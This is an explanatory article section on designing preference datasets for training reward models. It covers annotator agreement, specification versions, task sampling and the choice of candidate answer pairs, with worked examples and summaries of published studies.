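As a measure of agreement the paper gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70. Like kappa, alpha makes allowance for chance:

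α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, here the share of paired judgments of the same item that differ. D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random among the items. Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs, each answer wins about half the time, and they disagree on 20 pairs. Then D_o is 0.20, D_e is about 0.50, and alpha is 0.60. If the team discards 15 of the 20 disputed pairs, 5 disagreements remain among 85 pairs, and alpha rises to 0.88 even though no label has become more accurate. Jin and colleagues don't state whether they calculated alpha before or after discarding the disputed samples. If they calculated it afterward, 0.70 measures agreement only on the remaining, easier cases.

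Discarding disputed pairs is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs defensible answers, but riskier for training data. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports better summarisation results after training when the reward model had learned from pairs with a range of agreement levels. This is plausible because a reward model trained only on unanimous pairs can't learn which responses should get similar scores.

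The same project offers some evidence that reward models can use written criteria. Its training data included 69,000 pairs with criteria, but GPT-4o wrote these, and other models checked them. The reward model chose correctly on 75% of the benchmark's text items when trained with these pairs and on 55% when trained without them. The underlying model had scored 61% before any reward training, so learning from ordinary preference pairs had apparently made it less able to follow a stated criterion.

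### When the examples become the rule

Most specifications explain their rules with examples, and annotators may copy more from these than the team intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language-understanding datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a single word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the questions that workers wrote. In the part of one dataset about how long events last, all three examples used the form "How long…", and so did 88% of the collected test questions, although there are many other ways to ask about duration.

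To test whether the examples caused the patterns, Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, and the patterns became much rarer. Showing more examples did not reliably prevent the patterns. In five datasets that had used relatively many examples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions. Variety seems to be what matters, so Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of diverse examples and looking for repeated patterns during collection.

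The finding applies to preference data only by analogy, because annotators who compare answers don't write anything that could repeat a phrase. But if the better answer in every worked example is the more cautious one, annotators may similarly conclude that they should always prefer caution, and the reward model will learn that preference from their comparisons. A team can guard against this by including examples in which the kind of answer that usually loses is the better one. In the flight example, this could be a pair in which a confident, specific answer is correct and beats a vague one.

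The amount of detail in instructions can also mislead annotators. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that categories with longer definitions can seem more important than others. The InstructGPT excerpt lists six examples of helpful behaviour, four of harmless and three of truthful, although truthfulness is supposed to outrank helpfulness. It is unknown whether this affected anyone's choices.

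### Piloting a first specification

A team can find many of these problems by trying the specification on a small sample. Suppose it is building an assistant that answers tenants' questions about renting. Its first specification reads: "Choose the answer that would help the tenant more, but never reward a false one." Two annotators independently judge the same 200 pairs and write a short reason for each choice. They agree on 142 pairs, or 71%. A researcher reads the other 58 and sorts them by the cause of the disagreement.

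| Cause of disagreement | Pairs | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| One answer gives a specific legal deadline or sum that neither annotator checked; the other says where to look it up | 24 | Rewrites the rule |
| One annotator misread an answer | 13 | Discusses the pairs with the annotator |
| The answers are almost equally good | 12 | Leaves the labels as they are |
| One annotator prefers a sympathetic tone, the other a brisk one | 9 | Leaves it to the annotators for now |

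The largest group of disagreements comes from a gap in the specification. One annotator treated an unchecked deadline as helpful, while the other treated it as possibly false. Version 2 of the specification adds: "If an answer states a deadline, a sum or a legal duty, look it up on the official page linked in the task. If you can't confirm it, treat it as false."

The team now has to relabel every pair that the new rule affects, including those on which the annotators had agreed. Suppose 60 of the 200 pairs, the 24 disputed ones and 36 others, contain such a claim. After relabeling, the annotators disagree on only 8 of the 60. On 11 of the 36 pairs where they had agreed, both now choose the other answer. Both had been rewarding confident figures out of habit, much as the annotators in the copying episode may have shared a shortcut. Annotators who make the same mistake still agree with each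 other, so the team can't detect it from the agreement rate.

Agreement on the whole pilot rises to 79%, but this overstates the improvement in version 2, because the researcher wrote the new rule after reading these same pairs. A fairer test would use new pairs. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 71% also has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A pilot of this size will reveal a problem that affects one pair in eight, but it could easily miss one that affects one pair in 200.

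Finally, the team stores the rules' version number with each label and keeps the text of old versions, so that people can later find the labels made under version 1.

### Mixing labels from two versions

Specifications usually keep changing after the pilot, as InstructGPT's did. Suppose our team discovers the problem with unchecked deadlines only after it has collected 2,000 labels on pairs of this kind. Annotators chose the cautious answer 30% of the time under version 1 and choose it 90% of the time under version 2. If the reward model's input doesn't show which version a label came from, the model fits the average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cautious answer's score minus its rival's is then log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of all labels that favour the cautious answer.

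| Version 1 labels | Version 2 labels | Share choosing the cautious answer | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 35% | −0.60 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0 | 200 | 90% | 2.20 |

After 200 new labels, the reward model still favours the unchecked deadline, and training would still push the policy towards inventing one. Even with equal numbers of old and new labels, the reward model learns a mild preference that neither version of the rules would have produced. In the scores, this would look like genuine disagreement among annotators. The team would do better to delete the 2,000 old labels and train on the 200 new ones, although relabelling the old pairs would be better still. The team can keep its labels on pairs the new rule doesn't affect.

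Contradictory labels do less damage if the reward model can distinguish the cases where each standard applies. Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data worked even though the two kinds of data favored conflicting behavior, probably because a request for help with a bank robbery looks different from a request for help with a letter. The reward model trained on the mixture was only slightly underconfident. With two versions of a rule about deadlines, the reward model can't make this distinction because the tenants' questions are the same. Worse, if the newer labels happen to cover answers from a newer model, the reward model may learn to apply a different standard to each model's writing style.

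A team could supply the missing clue by giving the reward model the text of version 1 or version 2 along with the two answers, just as Jin and colleagues' reward model receives the criterion. The model could then learn from all the labels, and the team would use it to score answers under version 2 only. Their experiments didn't cover successive versions of one specification, however. When a criterion conflicted with what an AI judge preferred without one, accuracy fell by 26% for GPT-4o-mini and by 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. A reward model trained on thousands of old labels might likewise revert to the old rule.

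## Which tasks go into the dataset

Annotators can apply a specification only to the tasks they receive, which most papers call prompts, so someone has to choose them. One approach is to sample real requests in proportion to how often people make them, since the finished policy will face the same mix. The other is to even out the mix so that common requests don't crowd out rare or difficult ones. Most teams compromise, often for practical reasons such as what their annotators can understand.

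### A task that makes up 0.5% of traffic

Suppose 0.5% of the questions to the tenants' assistant come from people whose landlord has just changed the locks. A bad answer could leave someone without a bed that night. The team can collect 10,000 comparisons, one per task. If it draws the tasks at random from its logs, about 50 will concern lockouts, though the number could easily be 36 or 64 by chance. If it then holds back a tenth of the data for testing, the test set will contain about five lockout tasks.

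In stratified sampling, the team sorts the logged tasks into groups and then decides how many to draw from each. Raising lockouts from 0.5% to 5% of the 10,000 comparisons gives 500, of which 50 go into the test set. The other tasks lose 450 of their 9,950 comparisons, or less than 5%. With 50 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the team may want to put a larger share of lockouts than of other tasks in the test set.

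The sample no longer matches real traffic, but the team can correct for this in evaluation by weighting each group by its share of traffic divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.1 for lockouts and about 1.05 for everything else. If the reward model picks the right answer in 60% of lockout pairs and 75% of the others, the unweighted accuracy is 74.3% and the weighted accuracy is 74.9%. The difference is small because the team changed the share of only one small group. Lockouts are such a small share of traffic that raising their accuracy from 60% to 90% would add just 0.15 percentage points to the weighted accuracy, so the team has to report accuracy on lockouts separately.

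In principle, training doesn't need these weights, because the best reward gap for a pair depends on how annotators divide over that pair, not on how often the task occurs. In practice, a reward model has limited capacity and little data, so the mix of tasks affects where it makes mistakes. If the team applied the weight of 0.1 in training, 500 lockout comparisons would count as much as 50, although they would still cover more varied cases than 50 comparisons would.

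Finding the tasks is harder. To get 500 lockout questions, the team has to search at least 100,000 logged questions. A classifier that catches 90% of lockout questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would return 450 real cases and 995 false ones, and someone would have to read all 1,445 to separate them. The 50 it missed would probably be the oddly worded ones, such as "my key doesn't fit anymore and he won't pick up".

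| Method | How the team chooses tasks | What happens to lockout questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from logs | Every logged task has the same chance | About 50 in 10,000 |
| Stratified sampling | It sorts logged tasks into groups and sets a quota for each | They fill their quota if the sorting finds enough of them |
| Sampling from a taxonomy | It lists subjects or uses, then finds or writes tasks for each | They appear if somebody put them on the list |
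| Selection by difficulty | It scores each task and keeps the easier or harder ones | They stay or go depending on their score, however important they are |

### What the logs leave out

Random sampling reproduces the mix of tasks in the logs, which may differ from the mix in real use. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most tasks from OpenAI's Playground, a web page where customers could try out models. They left out requests from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so people connected to OpenAI were overrepresented among the early users.

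The team also removed tasks that shared a long opening with another task, took no more than 200 from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training tasks. The 200-task cap stops a heavy user from filling the dataset with one template. Before there were suitable logs, contractors wrote tasks, some freely and some based on uses that people had described when they joined the waitlist. Contractors wrote about 20% of the 33,207 tasks used to train the reward model.

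Some important kinds of task were still rare. Only 0.4% of the reward model's training tasks, about 130, contained an explicit safety constraint. Few tasks in the training set had a false premise, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT often accepted false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers think people who deliberately look for such failures could supply the missing tasks.

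The same project provides some evidence for realistic tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks that favour tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two types made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. On customers' requests, the T0 and FLAN models beat a GPT-3 model trained on the project's own demonstrations only 27% and 30% of the time. Contractors had written almost nine in ten of the tasks behind those demonstrations, so the result supports choosing tasks that resemble real use, whether or not they come from logs. The evidence is limited because it concerns imitation training, and because the collections differed from the demonstrations in their answers as well as their tasks.

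Filters can narrow the mix further. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept only those from subreddits (topic forums) that the general public could understand. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, along with follow-ups to earlier posts, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts about topics such as graphic sex and suicide, which left 287,790. They then required a human summary of 24 to 48 tokens without much profanity, which left 123,169. Including longer and shorter summaries would have made it hard to separate quality from length, and the reward model later scored the discarded summaries lower on average.

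Each filter had a sensible purpose, but together they produced a rather narrow dataset. Two subreddits about relationships supplied 62% of the training posts, while the one about cooking supplied 114 posts, or 0.1%. The policy still summarized news articles well, which suggests that the narrowness did less harm than one might expect. But those summaries are not evidence of how it would handle posts about suicide, where a careless summary could matter most.

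The policy trained on the larger set of 287,790 posts, since reinforcement learning needs no human-written summaries. The comparisons and the policy training can therefore use different tasks. For example, the team with the tenants' assistant could devote 5% of its comparisons to lockouts and still train the policy on the natural mix of tasks.

### Real conversations in Project Lily

OpenAI now has a much larger source of real tasks in ChatGPT. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the news site 404 Media in September that hundreds of contractors read users' conversations to help improve ChatGPT's answers. A contractor reads the user's request, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what she believes the user wants, then rates and critiques several responses from ChatGPT. The ratings run from one to seven, according to *Inside Project Lily*, IBTimes Australia's summary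 of the investigation. A team could turn such ratings into comparisons.

The second step helps because annotators didn't write the requests and may misunderstand them, a problem Ouyang and colleagues had also noted. A written summary at least lets a reviewer see any misunderstanding.

The contractors don't see usernames, and a model called Privacy Filter is meant to remove personal details before they see the text. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes, for example with unusual identifiers and in short texts. Some conversations come with a summary of what the user discussed earlier, which may include where the user lives. Cox saw requests in which users had asked ChatGPT not to share the content. A stricter filter would protect these users better, but it could remove details a contractor needs to judge advice about somebody's illness or marriage.

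Privacy rules also affect the mix of tasks. The setting that allows ChatGPT conversations to be used to improve responses is on by default for consumer accounts but off for business and educational customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. A random sample of the eligible conversations would therefore include too few work and study tasks. It would also miss consumers who turned the setting off, probably including some with the most sensitive questions.

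### Balancing topics in the HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA built its preference datasets from logs but changed the mix of tasks. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) draws more than 95% of its tasks from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users had shared their conversations. The team removed code and languages other than English because their annotators weren't qualified to judge them. They added some of NVIDIA's own tasks, such as summarising a document or extracting information from it, which businesses need but ShareGPT users requested less often.

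They then grouped similar tasks into about 1,000 topics and sampled equally from each. A language model rated every task's complexity from 1 to 5 by counting its instructions and constraints. They also sampled equally from these levels, except that they gave the highest level double weight, so it would make up a third of the dataset if every level had enough tasks.

Sampling topics equally doesn't always help a rare task. With 1,000 topics, each gets 0.1% of the dataset. If lockout questions formed one topic, their share would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%, leaving 10 comparisons in 10,000 instead of 50. Only topics with less than 0.1% of the traffic would gain, so the effect of balancing depends on how many topics there are. According to the paper's appendix, the broad subject areas follow ShareGPT's distribution, which seems to contradict equal sampling. The number of topics may explain this too,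 since a popular area probably splits into many topics and so keeps a large share.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. The same model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which contained only business tasks. The HelpSteer2 version also did well on safety and reasoning, although Wang and colleagues hadn't focused on either. But HelpSteer2 also had stronger candidate answers and stricter quality control, so the choice of tasks may explain only part of the improvement.

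A year later NVIDIA restored the tasks it had left out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons, of which 46% are general, 22% involve code, 20% are in languages other than English and 12% concern science and mathematics. NVIDIA could add the extra subjects because it hired people with software experience, language skills or relevant degrees to judge them. It took the general and scientific tasks from WildChat-1M, a newer collection of conversations, and stratified the samples by topic and complexity.

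Within the code and language groups, however, they kept ShareGPT's proportions. Python makes up 38% of the code comparisons and the command language Bash 1%, or about 90 comparisons. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the team can set the few large shares it has an opinion about and let usage determine the rest. They also filtered out potentially unsafe tasks and responses, so a team that wants comparisons on dangerous requests has to get them elsewhere.

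Logs also go out of date. ShareGPT's conversations date from before April 2023, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have kept their requests in other languages simple because they expected little from ChatGPT. If so, the logs reflect what users thought an older model could do. Users will bring harder requests to a better model, and no sampling method can find those in old logs.

### Writing tasks from a taxonomy

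A team can avoid this dependence on past users by starting from a list of what the model should handle. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on the catalogue of undergraduate subjects at Chinese universities. It cuts the catalogue's 816 subjects to 724, mainly by removing some of the many foreign languages.

For each subject, a language model proposed types of question over three rounds, then made their descriptions clearer and more realistic. It wrote a task for each type and checked whether anything was missing, such as the article in a request to summarise an article. It also checked for tasks that no language model could carry out, and could rewrite these up to three times. GPT-4 produced 27,715 tasks this way, or about 38 per subject. When DeepSeek-V2 did the same job, its tasks were spread very similarly across the 12 main disciplines, so the list of subjects apparently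 controlled the mix as intended.

AI models also wrote the answers and the preference labels, and the models trained on this data beat others trained on existing open datasets. This shows that the tasks, answers and labels worked together, but not how well the tasks match what people ask. An undergraduate catalogue has no obvious place for a request to soften a rude email or a question from a tenant standing outside a locked door. The tasks average 379 tokens, while half of those used for InstructGPT's reward model had 64 or fewer. The comparison is rough because the languages and tokenizers differ, but the generated tasks do look more like exam questions than everyday requests.

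A taxonomy of uses would fit an assistant better, and Jin, Shen and colleagues mention that option. For the tenants' assistant, a housing adviser could probably list the main emergencies in an afternoon. The team could then search the logs for examples and write new ones where there are too few.

### Should a team drop unclear or difficult tasks?

Two studies from 2025 examine whether some individual tasks, as opposed to kinds of task, are better for training than others. Both rely on scores from AI models.

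Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, had a Llama model rate the quality of the tasks in five public preference datasets. In four, it rated more than 75% of the tasks as good or excellent. In the fifth, from the HelpSteer series, it rated 35% as average or worse, meaning they lacked context or left the user's intention unclear. The researchers then trained models on each dataset with DPO, using the same settings, and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The HelpSteer data raised the average score of a model based on Llama 3.1 from 50.1 to 50.4, while the best dataset, TuluDPO, raised it to 54.0.

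The datasets also differ in size, candidates and labels, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of task quality. Djuhera and colleagues came closer to isolating it by selecting the better samples from all five datasets. Their mixture was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on key benchmarks. But they selected on several signals at once, including whether a reward model agreed with the recorded preference, and they report that filtering on task quality alone wasn't enough.

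Their results for the code-only dataset are relevant to the dispute about balance because they show that a narrow set of tasks can damage other abilities, but doesn't always. The dataset raised the Llama-based model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. A model based on Qwen 2.5 made a similar gain in coding without any loss on the science questions.

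A dataset for training an assistant should include some unclear tasks, because real users write unclear requests. OpenAI's list of realistic examples includes one that reads, in full, "start with where". If the comparisons contain only well-formed tasks, the reward model has little chance to learn that asking the user to clarify can be the better answer. It makes more sense to drop only tasks for which annotators can't tell what a good answer would be.

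Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, studied the effect of task difficulty. They had a model write 10 answers to each of about 61,000 tasks, scored the answers with a public reward model, and counted a task as difficult if its average score was low. They then trained the model with DPO, either on the hardest quarter of the tasks or on an equal number of easier ones. For each task they sampled five answers and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions.

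| Model | Before DPO | Trained on the hardest quarter | Trained on easier tasks (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Leaving out the hardest quarter of the tasks worked slightly better than training on everything for the first two models, and made almost no difference for the strongest model. Keeping only the easiest 30% helped, but training from easy to hard didn't, and neither did using better preferred answers for the hard tasks.

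This is weak evidence against putting hard tasks into a human dataset. The measure of difficulty compares scores across tasks, which preference data doesn't properly fix, although GPT-4o's own difficulty ratings fell into the same quarter more than 85% of the time. The reward model also supplied the labels, and it may simply have been worse at judging answers to hard tasks. A qualified person might not have been. Most importantly, Xiao and colleagues trained policies, not reward models, so their result can't tell us which human comparisons make a reward model accurate. (A hard task can also have an easy choice between its candidates.)

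NVIDIA's double weight for complex tasks may therefore be compatible with that finding. HelpSteer2 measured the number of requirements in a task rather than how badly a model handled it, and people labeled the answers. A team can record difficulty and check results at each level without filtering by difficulty. If lockout questions are hard, keeping only the easiest 30% would remove most of them.

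### Keeping test tasks apart

To find out whether a choice of tasks worked, the team needs test data that doesn't overlap with the training data. Overlap is easy to miss because one task often appears in several comparisons. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 tasks, or about two per task. Suppose a team had exactly two per task and put a random tenth of the comparisons into the test set. For about 90% of the test comparisons, the other comparison on the same task would be in the training set. The reward model could then score well on the test by memorizing the task, or even one of the answers.

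Rankings make this worse, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one training set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they processed all pairs from a task together instead. All comparisons on a task should also go on the same side of the split between training and held-out data.

A customer who sends the same instructions with a different article each time creates many nearly identical tasks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore split their data by user (their appendix says by organisation), so that nobody's tasks appeared in both the training and test sets. Similarly, if forty neighbours ask the tenants' assistant about the same letter from their landlord, all forty questions should go in the same set.

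Splitting by user also shows how varied the test data is. InstructGPT's validation set for the reward model contained 14,399 customer tasks, an average of 28 per customer, so they came from only about 515 customers. Its results are less certain than they would be with 14,399 independent tasks.

With a proper split, a team can test the two approaches on its own data. From the 10,000 comparisons with 500 lockouts, it could draw one training set of 5,000 with 25 lockouts, as in real traffic, and another of the same size with 250. It would train a reward model on each and test both on the same held-out lockouts and ordinary questions. Published comparisons between datasets can't show which approach is better, because the candidates and annotators changed along with the tasks.

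## How far apart the candidate answers should be

Each task needs at least two candidate answers. If one is much better, annotators will usually choose it, but the reward model may soon have nothing left to learn from such pairs. Nearly equal answers could teach the model a fine distinction, but their labels are less reliable. Published experiments support both kinds of pair, partly because researchers define "difficult comparison" differently.

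### Three meanings of difficulty

A comparison may count as difficult when one answer is only slightly better by the standard in the specification, when annotators disagree about it, or when an existing reward model gives both answers nearly the same score. These often occur together, but not always, as some pairs from the tenants' assistant show.

| The two answers | True difference | Annotators | Existing reward model |
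|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct advice in different words | Very small | Divided | Small gap |
| The same text, except that one gives a wrong deadline | Large | Divided, unless they look up the deadline | Small gap, because the texts look alike |
| A short correct answer and a long one with an invented rule | Large | Mostly agree if they check | Possibly a large gap in favour of the wrong answer |
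| A sympathetic and a brisk answer with the same advice | None, if the specification ignores tone | Divided by taste | Depends on the data it learned from |

The dataset needs pairs like the one with the wrong deadline. A team might lose that pair by discarding those with low agreement. Looking for small reward gaps would find it, along with many pairs whose answers differ only in wording.

Once a pair is labeled, its gap can be given a sign by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. A negative gap means the reward model would have predicted the opposite choice. If the gap is −6, the scores are far apart, and either the label or the reward model is badly wrong. Several papers nevertheless rank pairs by this signed gap and call those with the most negative gaps difficult.

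### What one comparison can teach

A simple calculation shows why a team learns little from pairs that are very close or very lopsided. Suppose two answers differ by Δ on a known measure, such as the number of useful steps they list, and each unit adds s points of reward. The reward gap is then sΔ, and annotators choose the better answer with probability p = σ(sΔ). The team knows Δ and wants to estimate s.

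A pair helps to estimate s if different values of s would lead to clearly different choices. For example, if s is either 0.5 or 1, the better answer in a pair with Δ = 0.2 wins 52% of the time under the lower value and 55% under the higher, so a label gives almost no evidence about which value is right. With Δ = 8, the figures are 98% and nearly 100%, which doesn't help much either. A pair with Δ = 2.4 is more useful because the figures are 77% and 92%.

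Fisher information measures this precisely. The more information a set of labels carries about s, the smaller the variance of the best estimate. One comparison carries

I = Δ² p(1 − p).

The factor Δ² is larger for pairs that are far apart, and p(1 − p) is larger for pairs whose outcome is uncertain. The table gives values for s = 1 under three assumptions about labels that annotators reverse through carelessness. These mistakes are in addition to the variation that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for.

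| Δ | Chance that the better answer wins | No mistakes | 10% of labels reversed | More reversals on closer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Without mistakes, a comparison gives the most information about s at a gap of Δ ≈ 2.4, where people split about 92 to 8. Learning s equally well would take more than twice as many comparisons at a gap of 1, and more than seven times as many at a gap of 0.5.

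If annotators reverse 10% of labels regardless of the gap, the better answer wins with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the information becomes [0.8Δp(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)]. The peak moves to about 1.8. The most lopsided pairs lose the largest share of their information. Without the reversals, a win for the weaker answer would be strong evidence that s is small, but now it is probably a labeling error.

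In practice, annotators probably make more mistakes when two answers are hard to tell apart. The last column is based on the assumption that the share of reversed labels approaches 30% as the gap shrinks to zero and halves with each unit added to the gap. This moves the peak back to about 2.4, and a pair with a gap of 1 now provides little more than a third of the information at the peak.

This is only an illustration, because a reward model has billions of weights instead of a single unknown, and nobody knows the gap between two answers before collecting labels. The best gap also depends on what the team wants to learn. If the team wants to measure the gap between two particular answers, the information is just p(1 − p), which is highest when the answers are equal. But a reward model mostly has to learn how much general qualities count, since it will score answers that nobody has labeled.

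With many qualities to learn about, the information becomes a matrix, the sum of p(1 − p)ddᵀ over all comparisons. Here p is the probability that the first answer is preferred, and the vector d lists how the two answers differ on each quality. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses this matrix to choose comparisons for the last layer of a reward model. The best pairs by this criterion differ in informative ways but have no obvious winner.

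Statisticians used the same matrix to design paired comparisons long before reward models existed. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) explains that the calculation is simpler if we assume people are indifferent between all the options. Then p is one half for every pair, and only the differences in d matter. A team without a reward model is in roughly this position, so it makes sense to start with candidates that differ in many respects.

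### How teams control the distance

A team can't set the gap between two answers directly, but it can influence the gap, for example by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each token. A temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. Two samples at a low temperature tend to be close, while samples at a higher temperature are more varied and more prone to mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues saw annotators agree less on closer pairs of summaries.

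The candidates can also come from different models, or from checkpoints of one model from different stages of training. For its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, Meta sampled the two answers from different variants of the model and varied the temperature. A strong and a weak model usually produce a pair with a clearer difference in quality. But if the strong model has a recognisable style, the reward model can predict most of the choices from style alone. Pairing a person's answer with a model's creates a similar problem.

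*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA recipe for training reasoning models, takes the good answer from the weaker model and the bad answer from the stronger one. The researchers say the pairs would otherwise be too easy for the reward model. Asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers didn't work. Instead, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the task to be slightly off-topic, had the stronger model answer the rewritten task, and paired that answer with the original task. For example, a tenant might ask how to get her deposit back and receive a fluent answer about how large a deposit may be.

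These generated pairs made up about 36,000 of the 82,000 in their dataset. The benefit is hard to judge because their published comparisons of reward models vary the underlying language model, not the data. The method also mainly teaches the reward model to recognize relevance. To teach accuracy, a team could change one fact in a correct answer, such as a deadline. The team would then know which answer should win, but the errors it introduces may not resemble the ones the policy will make.

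Another option is to collect several candidate answers for each task. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives a mixture of close pairs and pairs with a clear difference in quality, without anyone having to plan it. A ranking of nine contains eight pairs of adjacent answers and 28 pairs that are further apart. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of nine are about 3.0 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random answers.

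A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, but these aren't 36 independent judgments. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, she has also put A above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 separate choices could. If she misreads one answer, up to eight pairs may be wrong.

Shuffling the pairs made InstructGPT's reward model overfit because every answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the data trained the model on the same text eight times. Meta chose single pairs for Llama 2 mainly to cover more varied tasks.

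### The evidence against close pairs

The most systematic experiment on the distance between candidates used AI labels. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, had four language models write 200 answers to each task and scored them all with a public reward model. From each set they picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers make 21 possible pairings, and they used DPO to train one policy per pairing from each model, for a total of 84.

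The best pairs generally combined an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. Trained on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Pairing the best answer with the worst lowered the win rate by about 3 percentage points. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean, and so nearly as good as the chosen one, the win rate was only 34.6%. But none of the 84 policies was worse than the model it started from.

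The training losses fit the idea that the answers in a pair can be too close together or too far apart. When the best answer was paired with one that scored two standard deviations above the mean, the loss hardly fell, so the policy couldn't learn to tell them apart. When the best answer was paired with the worst, the loss fell furthest but the resulting policy wasn't the best, which Xiao, Ye and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting.

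The exact distance probably matters less than avoiding the extremes. An answer two standard deviations below the mean is roughly the fifth worst of 200. As a substitute that needs fewer answers, the researchers recommend the lowest-scoring of five random answers. This also worked well, although in a normal distribution that answer is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

A close pair may also be worse for DPO than for a reward model. If the rejected answer is one standard deviation above the mean, it is better than most of the policy's answers, yet DPO trains the policy to make it less likely relative to the chosen one. A reward model only has to learn to score one good answer slightly higher than another.

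In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, each with the data in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models overall scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on those labels.

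In one close pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. Both answers ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind, and the average gap is 0.003. In a clear pair, one answer refuses to give a singer's home address and the other offers it, and the gap is 9.2. To check that the gaps were meaningful, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation data. It chose the same answer as the human annotators in 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54% of pairs with gaps near zero and 16% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps.

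They then sorted the training data by gap, divided it into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each.

| Part of the data | Result on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20%, with negative gaps | Worse than chance |
| Next 20%, with gaps around zero | About 50% accuracy |
| Remaining 60% | Much better than chance |
| Highest 10% on its own | Good, but not the best |

Reversing the labels of the lowest 20% of pairs improved the results, so many of those labels were probably wrong. With the highest 10%, the training loss soon approached zero while the validation loss rose, which the Fudan researchers attribute to superficial patterns that are enough to tell the answers apart. These results are some support for keeping pairs of moderate difficulty. But the poor result for gaps around zero is weaker evidence against including such pairs than it seems, because the label of a near-tie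 is close to a coin flip and a model trained only on those labels can't do well.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that difficult pairs can do harm even when their labels are right. To measure difficulty, they trained models with DPO on half of each dataset, measured the loss on the other half, and averaged the results over repeated splits. A high loss means the models gave the recorded choice a low probability. Training on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI labels, or the easiest 60% of a smaller and cleaner dataset produced better policies than training on everything. Leaving out difficult pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16%.

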